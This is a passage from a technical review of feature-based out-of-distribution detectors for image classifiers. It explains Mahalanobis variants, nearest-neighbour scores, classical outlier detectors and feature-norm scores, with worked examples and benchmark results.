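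For this network, house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in directions that classification barely uses. The argument from the null space of W depends on this finding but cannot establish it alone. The finding also suggests that the Mahalanobis score and output-side scores detect different things, so Kamoi and Kobayashi combined them. They tested a DenseNet, another convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as an OOD set not used for tuning. ODIN had an AUROC of 68.2%, their single-Gaussian score over all layers had 74.1%, and the combination had 86.3%.

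### Are the features Gaussian?

The features of a ResNet cannot be exactly Gaussian, because they are averages of non-negative numbers and a Gaussian always gives some probability to negative ones. Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues (2023) add, in *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers*, that ordinary training does not push each class towards a single Gaussian cluster. Photographs of one class from different viewpoints may well form several clusters. They split such classes during training, so their method is not post-hoc.

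Formal tests have also rejected normality. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports this result for all ten classes, using the logits of a handwritten-digit classifier. With an ordinary linear head, the logits are a linear function of the features. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, so non-Gaussian logits imply non-Gaussian features.

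These rejections are less serious than they sound. One test's statistic equals 1 for perfectly normal data, and its values for the ten digits ranged from 0.983 to 0.998. With thousands of images per class, even a tiny deviation is statistically significant. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) similarly argues that another common test can reject normality in high dimensions even when the deviation doesn't affect methods that assume normality. A detector only has to rank images correctly, and it may still do so with a poorly fitting density.

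One can also fit a more flexible density with a normalising flow, a chain of invertible transformations that turns a simple Gaussian into a more complicated distribution while keeping the density computable. Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, proved that a flow with only a linear step reproduces the ordinary Gaussian fit, then trained non-linear steps on top of that fit. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with settings tuned on adversarial images, the share of Tiny ImageNet images rejected rose from 56.7% to 77.5%. For one trained on CIFAR-10, with settings tuned on OOD images, the share of SVHN images rejected rose only from 96.4% to 96.5%. Both comparisons use all layers, so they don't measure how much a flow would gain on the penultimate features alone.

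### Two million covariances

For a ResNet-50, Σ has 2,048 × 2,049 / 2 distinct entries, or about 2.1 million. The score uses the inverse of Σ, so small errors in small variances become large errors in distance.

The effect is easy to calculate for data that really are Gaussian. The average squared distance of the training vectors from their own fitted Gaussian is always exactly D, the number of features. For new vectors from the same distribution, it's roughly

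D × n / (n − D)

where n is the number of training vectors. With 2,000 features and 5,000 images, the size of one CIFAR-10 class, new vectors average 3,333 instead of 2,000. Perfectly ordinary images then look like outliers. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated this case and found that outliers stood out only beyond a distance of about 62. With 20,000 training vectors, the limit fell to about 50.

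Using one Σ for all classes largely removes this error. All 50,000 CIFAR-10 images then contribute to the estimate, and the inflation is about 4%. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, it's about 0.2%. This calculation assumes that new features spread out as much as training features, but Hui and colleagues found that new features spread out more once the training features start to collapse. Where the training variance is close to zero, dividing by it can exaggerate the distance of new ID images as well as OOD ones.

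Maciejewski and colleagues also compared the AUROCs of several distances on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. The diagonal version ignores correlations between features and divides each feature by its variance.

| Distance to the nearest class mean | Random noise | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 98.8% | 93.0% | 87.4% |
| Diagonal, one set of variances per class | 94.6% | 86.6% | 86.3% |
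| Mahalanobis, one Σ per class | 100.0% | 89.3% | 85.9% |
| Mahalanobis, same Σ for all classes | 100.0% | 91.1% | 78.2% |

The standard Mahalanobis score was perfect on noise but nine points worse than plain Euclidean distance on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set. On SVHN it was slightly worse than Euclidean distance, whereas Kamoi and Kobayashi had found it better (93.9% against 89.3%), so the ranking evidently depends on the network as well as the test set.

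If there are fewer training images than features, some directions have an estimated variance of zero and Σ has no inverse. The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which ignores those directions. According to *Igeood* (2022), this is often necessary for the Mahalanobis score, but it discards useful evidence, because a deviation in a direction where no training image varies would be an especially strong sign of an unfamiliar input. Venkataramanan and colleagues instead keep only the directions that together explain 95% of the variance, which could discard the directions that revealed the house numbers.

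Shrinkage keeps all directions. It mixes Σ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ′ = (1 − α) Σ + α (average variance) I

In the two-dimensional example, the average variance is 2.02. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 changes the variances from 4 and 0.04 to 3.80 and 0.24. The squared distance of (0, 1) falls from 25 to 4.2, while that of (2, 0) stays close to 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α to minimise the expected error in Σ. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses shrinkage for text classifiers with a few examples per class, and *MM++* (2026) applies it to image features from several layers. The choice of Σ can matter a lot for near-OOD inputs, on which the score is weakest. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts Σ in a different way and raised the average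 AUROC of a ResNet-18 on near-OOD sets from 68.8% to 79.8%.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the weakness on near-OOD inputs to the equal weighting of directions. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. OOD images had clearly larger distances in the 120 directions with the most variance. ID and OOD images had similar distances in the remaining directions, which still contributed a large part of the total distance.

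An example with invented numbers shows how this hides the signal. Suppose that each of 640 terms has mean 1 and variance 2 for ID images, as it would for Gaussian features, and that 120 of them have mean 1.3 for OOD images. The OOD total is then 36 higher on average. Over the 120 useful terms, the ID total has a standard deviation of √240 ≈ 15.5, so the gap is 2.3 standard deviations. Over all 640 terms, the standard deviation is √1280 ≈ 35.8, so the same gap is only about one standard deviation.

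The fix is to fit one more Gaussian to all training features, ignoring the labels, with overall mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and to subtract the distance from it:

relative score = −minₖ (d²ₖ − d²₀), where d²₀ = (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀)

Up to constants, this compares how likely h is under the nearest class with how likely it is under the training data in general. In directions where the classes do not differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their terms cancel. Ren and colleagues confirmed this on simulated data in which only the first feature distinguished the classes and the OOD inputs. The AUROC rose from 83% to 100%.

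On real images the gains were smaller:

| Training set and OOD set | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |

The plain score did worse than the MSP on both pairs, and the relative score did slightly better. The relative score ends up so close to an output-side score for a mathematical reason. Σ₀ equals Σ plus the covariance of the class means, which spans at most C − 1 directions for C classes. After the subtraction, the relative score depends on h only through the differences between the Gaussian classifier's logits aₖ. Ten classes give nine independent differences, and the score can be computed from that classifier's probabilities alone.

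The distance that Ren and colleagues subtract comes from the same Gaussian that Kamoi and Kobayashi used on its own to detect house numbers, so the subtraction removes evidence as well as noise. Relative Mahalanobis is a sensible choice if the expected OOD inputs resemble the training classes, but it is riskier if they could be anything.

The relative score isn't always better on near-OOD inputs either. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained transformer on CIFAR-100 and measured 94.4% for the plain score and 93.1% for the relative one. They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features. For the wide residual network, they also replaced the Gaussians with a small normalising flow. The flow's density alone did a little better than the plain Gaussian score (76.1% against 74.9%), but the flow's ratio did worse than the Gaussian ratio (78.3% against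 81.0%). On this pair, taking a ratio improved the plain Gaussian score more than switching to the flow did.

### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) investigates why the score works well for some ImageNet models and badly for others. Its main example is SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy. With this model, the score accepted 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a near-OOD set, at the 95% threshold. With a less accurate transformer, a ViT-B/16 trained with the "augreg" recipe, it accepted only 31.3%.

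They found the difference in the length of the feature vectors. For a Gaussian in many dimensions, the squared length should stay close to

(sum of the variances in Σ) + ‖μₖ‖²

because it adds up many small contributions whose fluctuations largely average out. Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the real training features. The real lengths of SwinV2-B varied far more, both within classes and between them. Those of the augreg model behaved roughly as the Gaussian fit predicts.

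A small example shows how this harms detection. Class A has features of length 10, with a standard deviation of 2 sideways (at right angles to its mean). Class B has features of length 2, with a sideways standard deviation of 0.4. Relative to their lengths, both spread equally. If the classes are the same size, the common sideways variance is (4 + 0.16)/2 = 2.08, far too wide for B. An OOD image 1.5 to the side of B's mean is almost four of B's standard deviations away, but its squared distance is only 1.5²/2.08 = 1.1. An ordinary image of class A, 3 to the side of its mean, has a squared distance of 4.3, so the score ranks it as more likely to be OOD than the actual OOD image.

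Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length,

h′ = h / ‖h‖

and computes the means, Σ and the distances from these normalised vectors. Now both classes have a sideways standard deviation of about 0.2. The sideways part of the squared distance is about 9 for the OOD image and 2 for the ordinary one, which is the right order.

Müller and Hein checked in several ways whether normalisation brings real features closer to the assumptions. One check used quantile plots, which compare the sorted deviations from the class means along some direction with the values expected from a Gaussian. Gaussian data fall on a straight diagonal. For SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3-B, the plots bent away from the diagonal at the ends because extreme deviations were more common than a Gaussian predicts, and normalisation moved the plots closer to it.

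The variance-alignment score tests whether the classes have the same covariance. The features are first rescaled so that the common variance is 1 in every direction. The score is then the squared difference between a class's own variance and 1, averaged over all directions and classes. Normalisation lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3-B, but left it at 0.05 for the augreg model. The square roots of the SwinV2-B scores show that a typical class variance was off by about 50% before normalisation and 35% after it, so the class covariances became more similar but were still not equal.

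Müller and Hein provide the most direct evidence that length causes the errors. When they artificially lengthened the features of OOD images, the plain score detected the images better, and when they shortened the features, it detected them worse. Length also explains why the plain score fails on simple synthetic images, such as a plain black square. Such images cause little activity in the network, so their features are short and the plain score accepts them. With SwinV2-B, the plain score accepted more than 10% of the images for ten of the 17 kinds of synthetic image tested, but for none of them after normalisation.

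All these diagnostic results come from transformers. Normalisation helps ResNets less consistently. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the average FPR95 from 79.5% to 72.9% for a ResNet-18 and from 76.6% to 74.5% for a ResNet-34. It also helped 41 of 44 ImageNet models, but a ResNet-50 was one of the three exceptions.

### Using the distances to all classes

The Mahalanobis score and Mahalanobis++ use only the distance to the nearest class. *MahaVar* adds the variance of the distances across classes:

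score = −minₖ d²ₖ + α · (variance of d²ₖ over all classes)

The distances come from normalised features. The idea is that an ID image is close to one class and far from all others, so its distances have a high variance, while an OOD image is moderately far from every class. Suppose two images both have a squared distance of 20 to the nearest of five classes. The other four squared distances are 100 for the ID image and 60 for the OOD image. The minimum distance can't separate the images, but the variance is 1,024 for the ID image and 256 for the OOD image. With α = 0.05, their scores are 31.2 and −7.2, respectively.

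Neural collapse gives the idea some theoretical support. If the class means are evenly spaced and the features of an ID image stay near one of them, the image's variance has a guaranteed minimum. The paper proves that an OOD image has a lower variance if its features are nearly at right angles to every class mean. With 1,000 classes, even under perfect collapse, the cosine of each angle has to be below about 0.03. An OOD image that resembles one of the classes would be unlikely to meet that condition. A second result does not need this condition, but it assumes that ID features vary only within the space spanned by the class means, which the paper calls an idealised limit.

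In the decomposition of the distance, hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class, so the variance that MahaVar adds depends only on the logits aₖ. The variance therefore adds a measure of classification confidence to the distance, much as Kamoi and Kobayashi did by adding ODIN. Unlike the relative score, MahaVar keeps the evidence from directions that do not affect classification.

Averaged over a ResNet-50 and two transformers trained on ImageNet, the AUROC was 80.2% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 87.8% with the features normalised to unit length. Adding the variance to the plain score gave 86.8%, and adding it to the normalised score gave 88.6%. The gains from the two changes evidently overlap, since the variance adds less than one point after normalisation. The variance alone reached only 59.9%.

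The value of α also matters. On the ResNet-50, raising it from the best setting of 0.05 to 0.2 cut the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. Choosing α this way requires OOD images. A version based on a ratio doesn't use α and scored 88.4% on the ResNet-50, against 88.2% for the tuned sum, so the small gain doesn't seem to depend on tuning.

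## Nearest neighbours and general outlier detectors on the features

The Mahalanobis score summarises the training features by their class means and one covariance matrix, and it does badly when this summary fits the features poorly. A detector can instead keep the training features and measure how close a new image's features are to them. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) proposed the commonly used version, the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, partly because a statistical test rejected normality for the features of every class.

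### The kNN score

The method takes five steps:

1. Pass every training image through the network, divide each feature vector by its length, and store the results z₁, …, zₙ.
2. Do the same for the new image: z = h / ‖h‖.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from z to every stored vector and sort the distances.
4. Take the k-th smallest distance, rₖ. The score is −rₖ, so a higher score means a more familiar image.
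5. Set the threshold at the value that accepts 95% of ID images.

The ID images in step 5 should not be among the stored ones, because each would then have itself as a neighbour at distance 0. The score uses neither the labels nor the classifier head. Since all the vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos(angle), which depends only on their directions.

For example, suppose there are two features and k = 2. The training images of one class have features (10, 0) and (24, 7), and those of another have (0, 10) and (7, 24).

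| New image | Features | Distance to second neighbour, normalised | Distance to second neighbour, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (20, 4.5) | 0.22 | 11.0 |
| OOD | (2, 2) | 0.50 | 8.2 |

The ID image's feature vector points in nearly the same direction as those of the first class, while the OOD image's vector lies halfway between the classes. Normalised distances correctly rank the OOD image as farther from the training data. Without normalisation, the ID image is ranked as farther away, because long feature vectors are far apart even within a class.

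With k = 1, a single odd training photograph nearby is enough to make an OOD image look in-distribution, whereas a larger k requires several nearby training images. Sun and colleagues chose k from ten values between 1 and 5,000: 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

### Results with ordinary training

The fairest test of the score uses a network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. The table shows the FPR95 that Sun and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 are sets of scene photographs.

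| Score | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.7% | 45.2% | 54.6% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 10.2% | 27.5% | 55.2% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2% | 67.7% | 6.0% | 23.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| kNN | 28.0% | 18.5% | 24.7% | 26.7% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

The kNN score had the best average over the five sets, although Mahalanobis did better on three of them and energy on the other two. kNN avoided a large failure like that of Mahalanobis, which accepted 9.2% of the house numbers in SVHN but 67.7% of the LSUN photographs. kNN's more even performance is very useful when one doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect.

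The gap on SVHN fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that the house-number images stand out in low-variance directions, where the Mahalanobis distance magnifies deviations. Euclidean distance doesn't rescale deviations, so it probably misses some of this evidence.

On ImageNet, kNN had a lower average FPR95 than energy only because of texture images. With a ResNet-50, the average over four OOD sets was 54.7% for kNN, 58.4% for energy, 67.0% for the MSP and 87.4% for Mahalanobis. On the texture set, kNN had an FPR95 of 10.9% and energy 53.7%. On the other three sets, one of plants and two of scenes, kNN averaged 68.9%, against 60.0% for energy and 66.6% for the MSP. Energy also had a higher average AUROC over all four sets, 86.2% against 84.4% for kNN.

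Sun and colleagues wrote that nearest-neighbour distance on a standard classifier's features is "not performant". They got their strongest results from networks with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

### Normalisation, k and the share of data stored

Sun and colleagues tested the design choices on a contrastively trained ResNet-50, so the sizes of the effects may differ for ordinary networks.

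Normalisation mattered most. It lowered the average FPR95 by 61 points, to 38.5%. Without it, the detector must have accepted about 99% of OOD images, which is worse than the 95% a random score would accept. This happened because, as in the example above, ID images tended to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, which made their unnormalised distances larger.

Storing fewer training images hardly affected detection performance, provided that k was reduced too. The best k was 1,000 with the full training set and 10 with a random 1% of it, as expected, since the tenth neighbour in a 1% sample is typically about as far away as the thousandth in the full set. FPR95 also barely changed for the ordinary ResNet-50, at 54.3% with 1% of the data and 54.7% with all of it. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using the k-th distance.

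### The optimality theorem

Sun and colleagues also proved that thresholding rₖ can match the best possible detector, under certain assumptions. Suppose that a share ε of test images is OOD, and let p_in and p_out be the densities of ID and OOD features. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image with normalised features z is ID is

p(ID | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / ((1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z))

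The optimal detector accepts the image if this probability is at least some chosen level β. To apply the rule, one needs both densities.

The k-th distance gives an estimate of p_in. A ball around z with radius rₖ contains k of the n stored vectors, so the density near z is about k/n divided by the ball's volume. Normalised vectors with D entries lie on the surface of a sphere, where the volume grows as rₖ to the power D − 1:

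p_in(z) ≈ k / (c · n · rₖ^(D−1)), where c is a constant

No data are available for p_out, so the theorem assumes that OOD features are equally likely everywhere outside the regions where ID features are dense, and never occur inside them. Substituting both estimates into Bayes' rule reduces the optimal decision to a threshold on rₖ.

The assumption about p_out excludes the hardest cases, since near-OOD images are hard precisely because their features fall close to those of ID images. The match is also with a detector that uses the estimated p_in, not the true one. The estimate approaches the true density as n and k grow and k/n shrinks, with an error that depends on

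(k/n)^(1/(D−1)) + 1/√k

For CIFAR-10, with k = 50, n = 50,000 and D = 512, the first term is 0.987. Reducing it to 0.5 would require n/k to reach 2⁵¹¹. The theorem therefore explains why rₖ is a reasonable quantity to threshold, but it can't guarantee accuracy for any realistic training set size.

### Distances in 512 or 2,048 dimensions

That slow convergence is one form of the curse of dimensionality. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) connects it to a 1999 result about random data points. As the number of dimensions grows, the difference between the distances to the farthest and nearest points becomes negligible compared with the distance to the nearest.

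If 50,000 points are spread evenly over a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that holds only ten of them must have sides of length 0.9958, almost the whole width. In 512 dimensions, the sides must still be 0.983 long. Normalised vectors behave similarly. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are about 1.41 apart, give or take 0.03, so the nearest neighbour of a random vector is hardly nearer than any other.

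Trained features are far from random, however. They cluster by class, and nine directions were enough for classification in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network. An ID image therefore has many neighbours that are much closer than average. The many directions irrelevant to the classes are a more realistic worry, because they may add noise to every distance.

Ghosal and colleagues responded by changing the training. For each image and class, their network computes the logit using only the features that contribute most to it, about a quarter of the total. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered the average FPR95 of kNN from 47.2% to 31.3%. Training with randomly chosen features gave 42.2%, so the choice of features accounts for most of the gain. Keeping 5% of the features made detection worse than keeping a quarter. In their formula, the detector still measures distances between whole feature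 vectors, which suggests that the training helps more by changing what the features contain than by reducing their number.

### Memory and search time

The kNN score needs the ImageNet training features at test time, which take up roughly 10 gigabytes, whereas the detector in *CORE* (2026) stores one vector per class and needs only about 8 megabytes. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports nearly 20 gigabytes for kNN and 16 milliseconds per search. Storing each number in eight bytes instead of four would account for the larger size.

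The search time and memory use of kNN are fairly easy to reduce. In the ImageNet experiments of Sun and colleagues, an image took 7.0 milliseconds with the MSP and 10.3 with kNN on the full training set. With 1% of the training set, which takes about 100 megabytes, kNN was as fast as the MSP. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes further savings from storing each number in two bytes and from finding the nearest neighbours only approximately.

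The kernel method avoids the nearest-neighbour search. It passes the features through 4,096 random functions, projects the result onto the main directions of the training data, and scores an image by how much the projection loses. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of training images.

A fixed summary is still easier to maintain if the training data keep changing, because a neighbour index has to change with them.

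### Local outlier factor, isolation forest and one-class SVM

Statisticians and data miners developed general outlier detectors long before anyone applied them to network features. These detectors take a table of numbers with one row per item, so they work directly on stored feature vectors.

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. In simplified form, the density is 1 divided by the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, and

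LOF = (average density of the neighbours) / (density of the point)

Suppose training images are typically 0.1 from their neighbours in one class and 0.4 in another. A new image 0.3 from its neighbours has an LOF of 3 if it is next to the compact class and 0.75 if it is next to the loose one. Only the first value indicates an outlier, whereas kNN would give the image the same score in both cases. The full definition of LOF also smooths out very small distances.

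An isolation forest is a collection of random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a random feature and cuts the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, until most points are alone. Points with extreme values need few cuts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest* (2020) applies the method to features from a trained convolutional network, with the score

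0.5 − 2^(−L/L₀)

where L is the image's average number of cuts and L₀ is the typical number. An image with L = L₀ scores 0, and one that needs half as many cuts scores −0.21. Each cut looks at one feature, so the method can easily miss an image whose individual features are all ordinary but whose combination is not.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training data. Its usual score is

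(sum over i of αᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²)) − ρ

The exponential measures similarity to training image i. Fitting the machine determines the weights αᵢ, most of which are usually zero, and the offset ρ. The user chooses γ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a limit on the share of training images outside the boundary.

Sun and colleagues compared these methods on penultimate features of a contrastively trained ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

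| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 65.5% | 77.0% |
| One-class SVM | 52.3% | 65.2% |
| Local outlier factor | 40.1% | 93.5% |
| kNN | 11.1% | 97.9% |

The settings may explain part of these large gaps. Sun and colleagues chose k for kNN by validation and list a single setting for each of the other methods. For the SVM they used γ = 1/512. If they normalised the features as they did for kNN, no two vectors are more than √2 apart, and every similarity lies between 0.996 and 1. The score is then little more than the distance from one central point, which describes ten classes poorly. For the isolation forest, they built each tree from 256 images. A tree of that size typically isolates an image in about ten cuts, so it uses only a few of the 512 features.

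Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, tested the one-class SVM on features from ordinary cross-entropy training. They trained one ResNet-18 on half the ImageNet classes and another on half the Places classes, and tuned the detectors using random noise as the OOD data. They computed the Mahalanobis score from the final features only. The table gives AUROCs.

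| Training classes | OOD images | MSP | One-class SVM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from ImageNet | Noise | 97.6% | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| 500 from ImageNet | Places | 82.3% | 82.8% | 59.2% |
| 500 from ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 78.5% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| 217 from Places | Noise | 75.8% | 80.4% | 99.6% |
| 217 from Places | ImageNet | 60.4% | 62.4% | 69.3% |
| 217 from Places | Other Places classes | 58.9% | 61.7% | 71.4% |

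The SVM did slightly better than the MSP in five of the six rows but nine points worse on unseen ImageNet classes. A single boundary around 500 classes probably encloses much of the space between them, where similar new classes are likely to fall. The feature-based detectors do better relative to the MSP on Places, where the network classified only 55% of test images correctly. Roady and colleagues attribute the weakness of output-based scores on Places to this low accuracy.

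In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) applied an isolation forest to the softmax probabilities of EfficientNets, so their results are not evidence of how it would perform on a ResNet's penultimate features. Averaged over five training sets, the isolation forest and the MSP both had an AUROC of 85%. The isolation forest was better on CIFAR-10 (92% against 89%) and much worse on CIFAR-100 (71% against 86%).

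### Combining neighbours with a Gaussian

The uneven results for Mahalanobis and kNN on CIFAR-10 suggest that a combination might do better than either. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, add the two kinds of evidence:

score = −√D · log rₖ + log g

Here rₖ is the neighbour distance between normalised penultimate features, and D is the number of these features. The density g comes from a single Gaussian, shared by all classes, that describes the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer of the network. Rajasekaran and colleagues argue that these values restore information that earlier layers held and that normalisation removed, including the overall strength of the response.

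With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the combination raised kNN's AUROC from 93.0% to 94.6% on far-OOD sets and from 90.6% to 91.1% on near-OOD sets. With CIFAR-100, it raised the far-OOD AUROC from 82.4% to 85.9% but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 80.2% to 78.8%. Most of the far-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 came from house numbers, where the AUROC rose from 84.2% to 97.7%, while handwritten digits became harder to detect.

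The factor √D fixes the balance between the terms, and Rajasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't adapt to the data. Because g uses values from the whole network, the gains are not evidence that the penultimate features contain information that kNN does not capture.

### Bounding boxes

A box summary records the minimum and maximum of every feature over a group of training images. It takes less space than a neighbour index and makes weaker assumptions than a Gaussian. An earlier detector of this kind flagged a new image if its features fell outside all the boxes of its predicted class. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaced this yes-or-no test with a graded score.

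One method splits each class into clusters and fits a box to each cluster, with a range for every feature. For a new image, it counts the features outside each box of the predicted class and takes the smallest count. A variant adds up how far the features fall outside their ranges. If a box has the ranges 0.1 to 0.3, 0 to 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.6, an image with features (0.35, 0.1, 0.2) is outside the first range by 0.05 and the third by 0.2, so its count is 2 and its distance is 0.25. A higher count or distance means a less familiar image.

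A graded score is necessary because even an ordinary image falls outside its cluster's range on some features, by a rough calculation about 14 of 512 on average. The number of clusters per class is the square root of the number of images, so a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 images has 70 clusters of about 71 images each. A new image from one of these clusters has a 2/72 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum on any given feature, which gives about 14 violations over 512 features.

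Each of the 700 boxes for CIFAR-10 needs two numbers per feature, so together they take about 36 times less storage than all 50,000 feature vectors, and detection is only slightly worse. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-18s, with boxes built only from normalised penultimate features.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 93.0% | 90.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
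| Boxes | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |

The default version of Yahiaoui and colleagues' method also monitors convolutional layers. On CIFAR-100, this raised the far-OOD figure to 88.0% but lowered the near-OOD figure to 77.5%.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, boxes from the penultimate features and one convolutional layer had a near-OOD AUROC of 75.5%, against 71.1% for kNN. Averaging the counts over all classes, weighted by the softmax probabilities, raised the AUROC to 78.6%. With 1,000 classes, the predicted class is often uncertain, and an image should not be flagged as OOD merely because the network predicted the wrong one of two similar breeds.

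## Scores that use feature length, subspaces and the classifier's weights

The Mahalanobis and kNN scores depend on where an image's feature vector h lies relative to the training features. Other detectors use simpler properties of h, such as its length, how much of it lies in the main directions of the training data, or how it relates to the head's weights W. Most of these detectors start from the logits and correct them using h.

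### Why unfamiliar images often have short features

The feature norm, ‖h‖, is the Euclidean length of h. In many trained classifiers, it tends to be smaller for OOD images than for ID images, which is why kNN failed without normalisation on the contrastively trained ResNet-50 of Sun and colleagues.

One explanation for why ID images have longer features than OOD images is that training lengthens the features of the images it uses. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margin between the correct logit and the others grows, and a longer h increases that margin. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives this explanation, but also warns that unrecognisable images can activate a network's filters strongly. Park, Chai and colleagues argue in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) that the explanation is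 not general. When they trained a network with weight decay, the features became shorter overall, but the gap between ID and OOD images remained.

The familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, holds that training produces channels for things that help to recognise the known classes, such as fur, ears or wheels. An unknown object contains fewer of these things, so it activates fewer channels strongly, which makes h shorter and the largest logit lower. On this view, a low score reflects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

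The hypothesis predicts three kinds of mistake. A dog half hidden by a fence may look OOD because some of its familiar features are missing. A photograph of a dog beside an unknown machine has all the dog's features, so the detector accepts it and misses the machine. A wolf shares most of its visible parts with dogs and activates nearly the same channels, so the network may classify it as a dog. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this last problem, in which networks confidently mistake new classes for similar known ones, the "familiarity trap".

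### Length as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They measure length by the sum of the absolute values, ‖h‖₁. In a ResNet this is simply the sum of the features, because none of them is negative. For the penultimate layer, their argument goes as follows:

1. Replace every weight in W by its sign, +1 or −1. This gives a cruder classifier. Its logit for a class is the sum of the features with positive weights minus the sum of those with negative weights.
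2. Suppose that training has pushed the features with negative weights for the correct class to zero. Then there is nothing to subtract, and the crude logit of the correct class equals ‖h‖₁.
3. No crude logit can exceed ‖h‖₁, so ‖h‖₁ is the maximum logit of the crude classifier.

For example, let h = (3, 2, 0, 1), and let the correct class have the signs +, +, −, −. The crude logit is 3 + 2 − 0 − 1 = 4, and ‖h‖₁ is 6. If training reduces the last feature to 0, both become 5.

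The feature norm should then detect OOD images about as well as a maximum logit does and make similar mistakes. The proof covers fully connected networks. It does not show that OOD images get low confidence, which Park and colleagues assume on the basis of earlier theory. They checked the approximation on a five-layer fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, and the gap between the norm and the crude logit shrank during training.

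Because the argument applies to any set of labels, they also trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 images with five labelling schemes: the real classes, a separate class for every image, the same with randomly altered copies of each image, random labels of two kinds, and one label for everything. The norm separated training images from OOD images under every scheme except the single label. It also separated new ID images from OOD images, but only if images with the same label had related content.

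This result fits the familiarity hypothesis fairly well. A network trained on random labels has to memorise individual photographs, and the features it learns to do this need not respond to other photographs of the same kind of object.

### Counting the inactive features

The sum of the features can't distinguish an h with a few strong features from one with many weak ones. Yet the second step of the argument says that training also switches features off for ID images. Park and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the number of non-zero features, which gives the negative-aware norm (NAN):

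NAN = ‖h‖₁ / (number of features above zero)

The vectors (5, 5, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) both sum to 10, but their NANs are 5 and 2.5. One cannot tell from the logits alone how many features produced them.

How much the division helps depends on the network. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 92.4% for the plain sum to 94.9% for NAN. For a contrastively trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised the AUROC from 58.0% to 92.3% and lowered FPR95 from 95.2% to 31.6%. The plain sum was barely better than chance on ImageNet, so nearly all of NAN's ability to detect out-of-distribution inputs there came from the number of active features.

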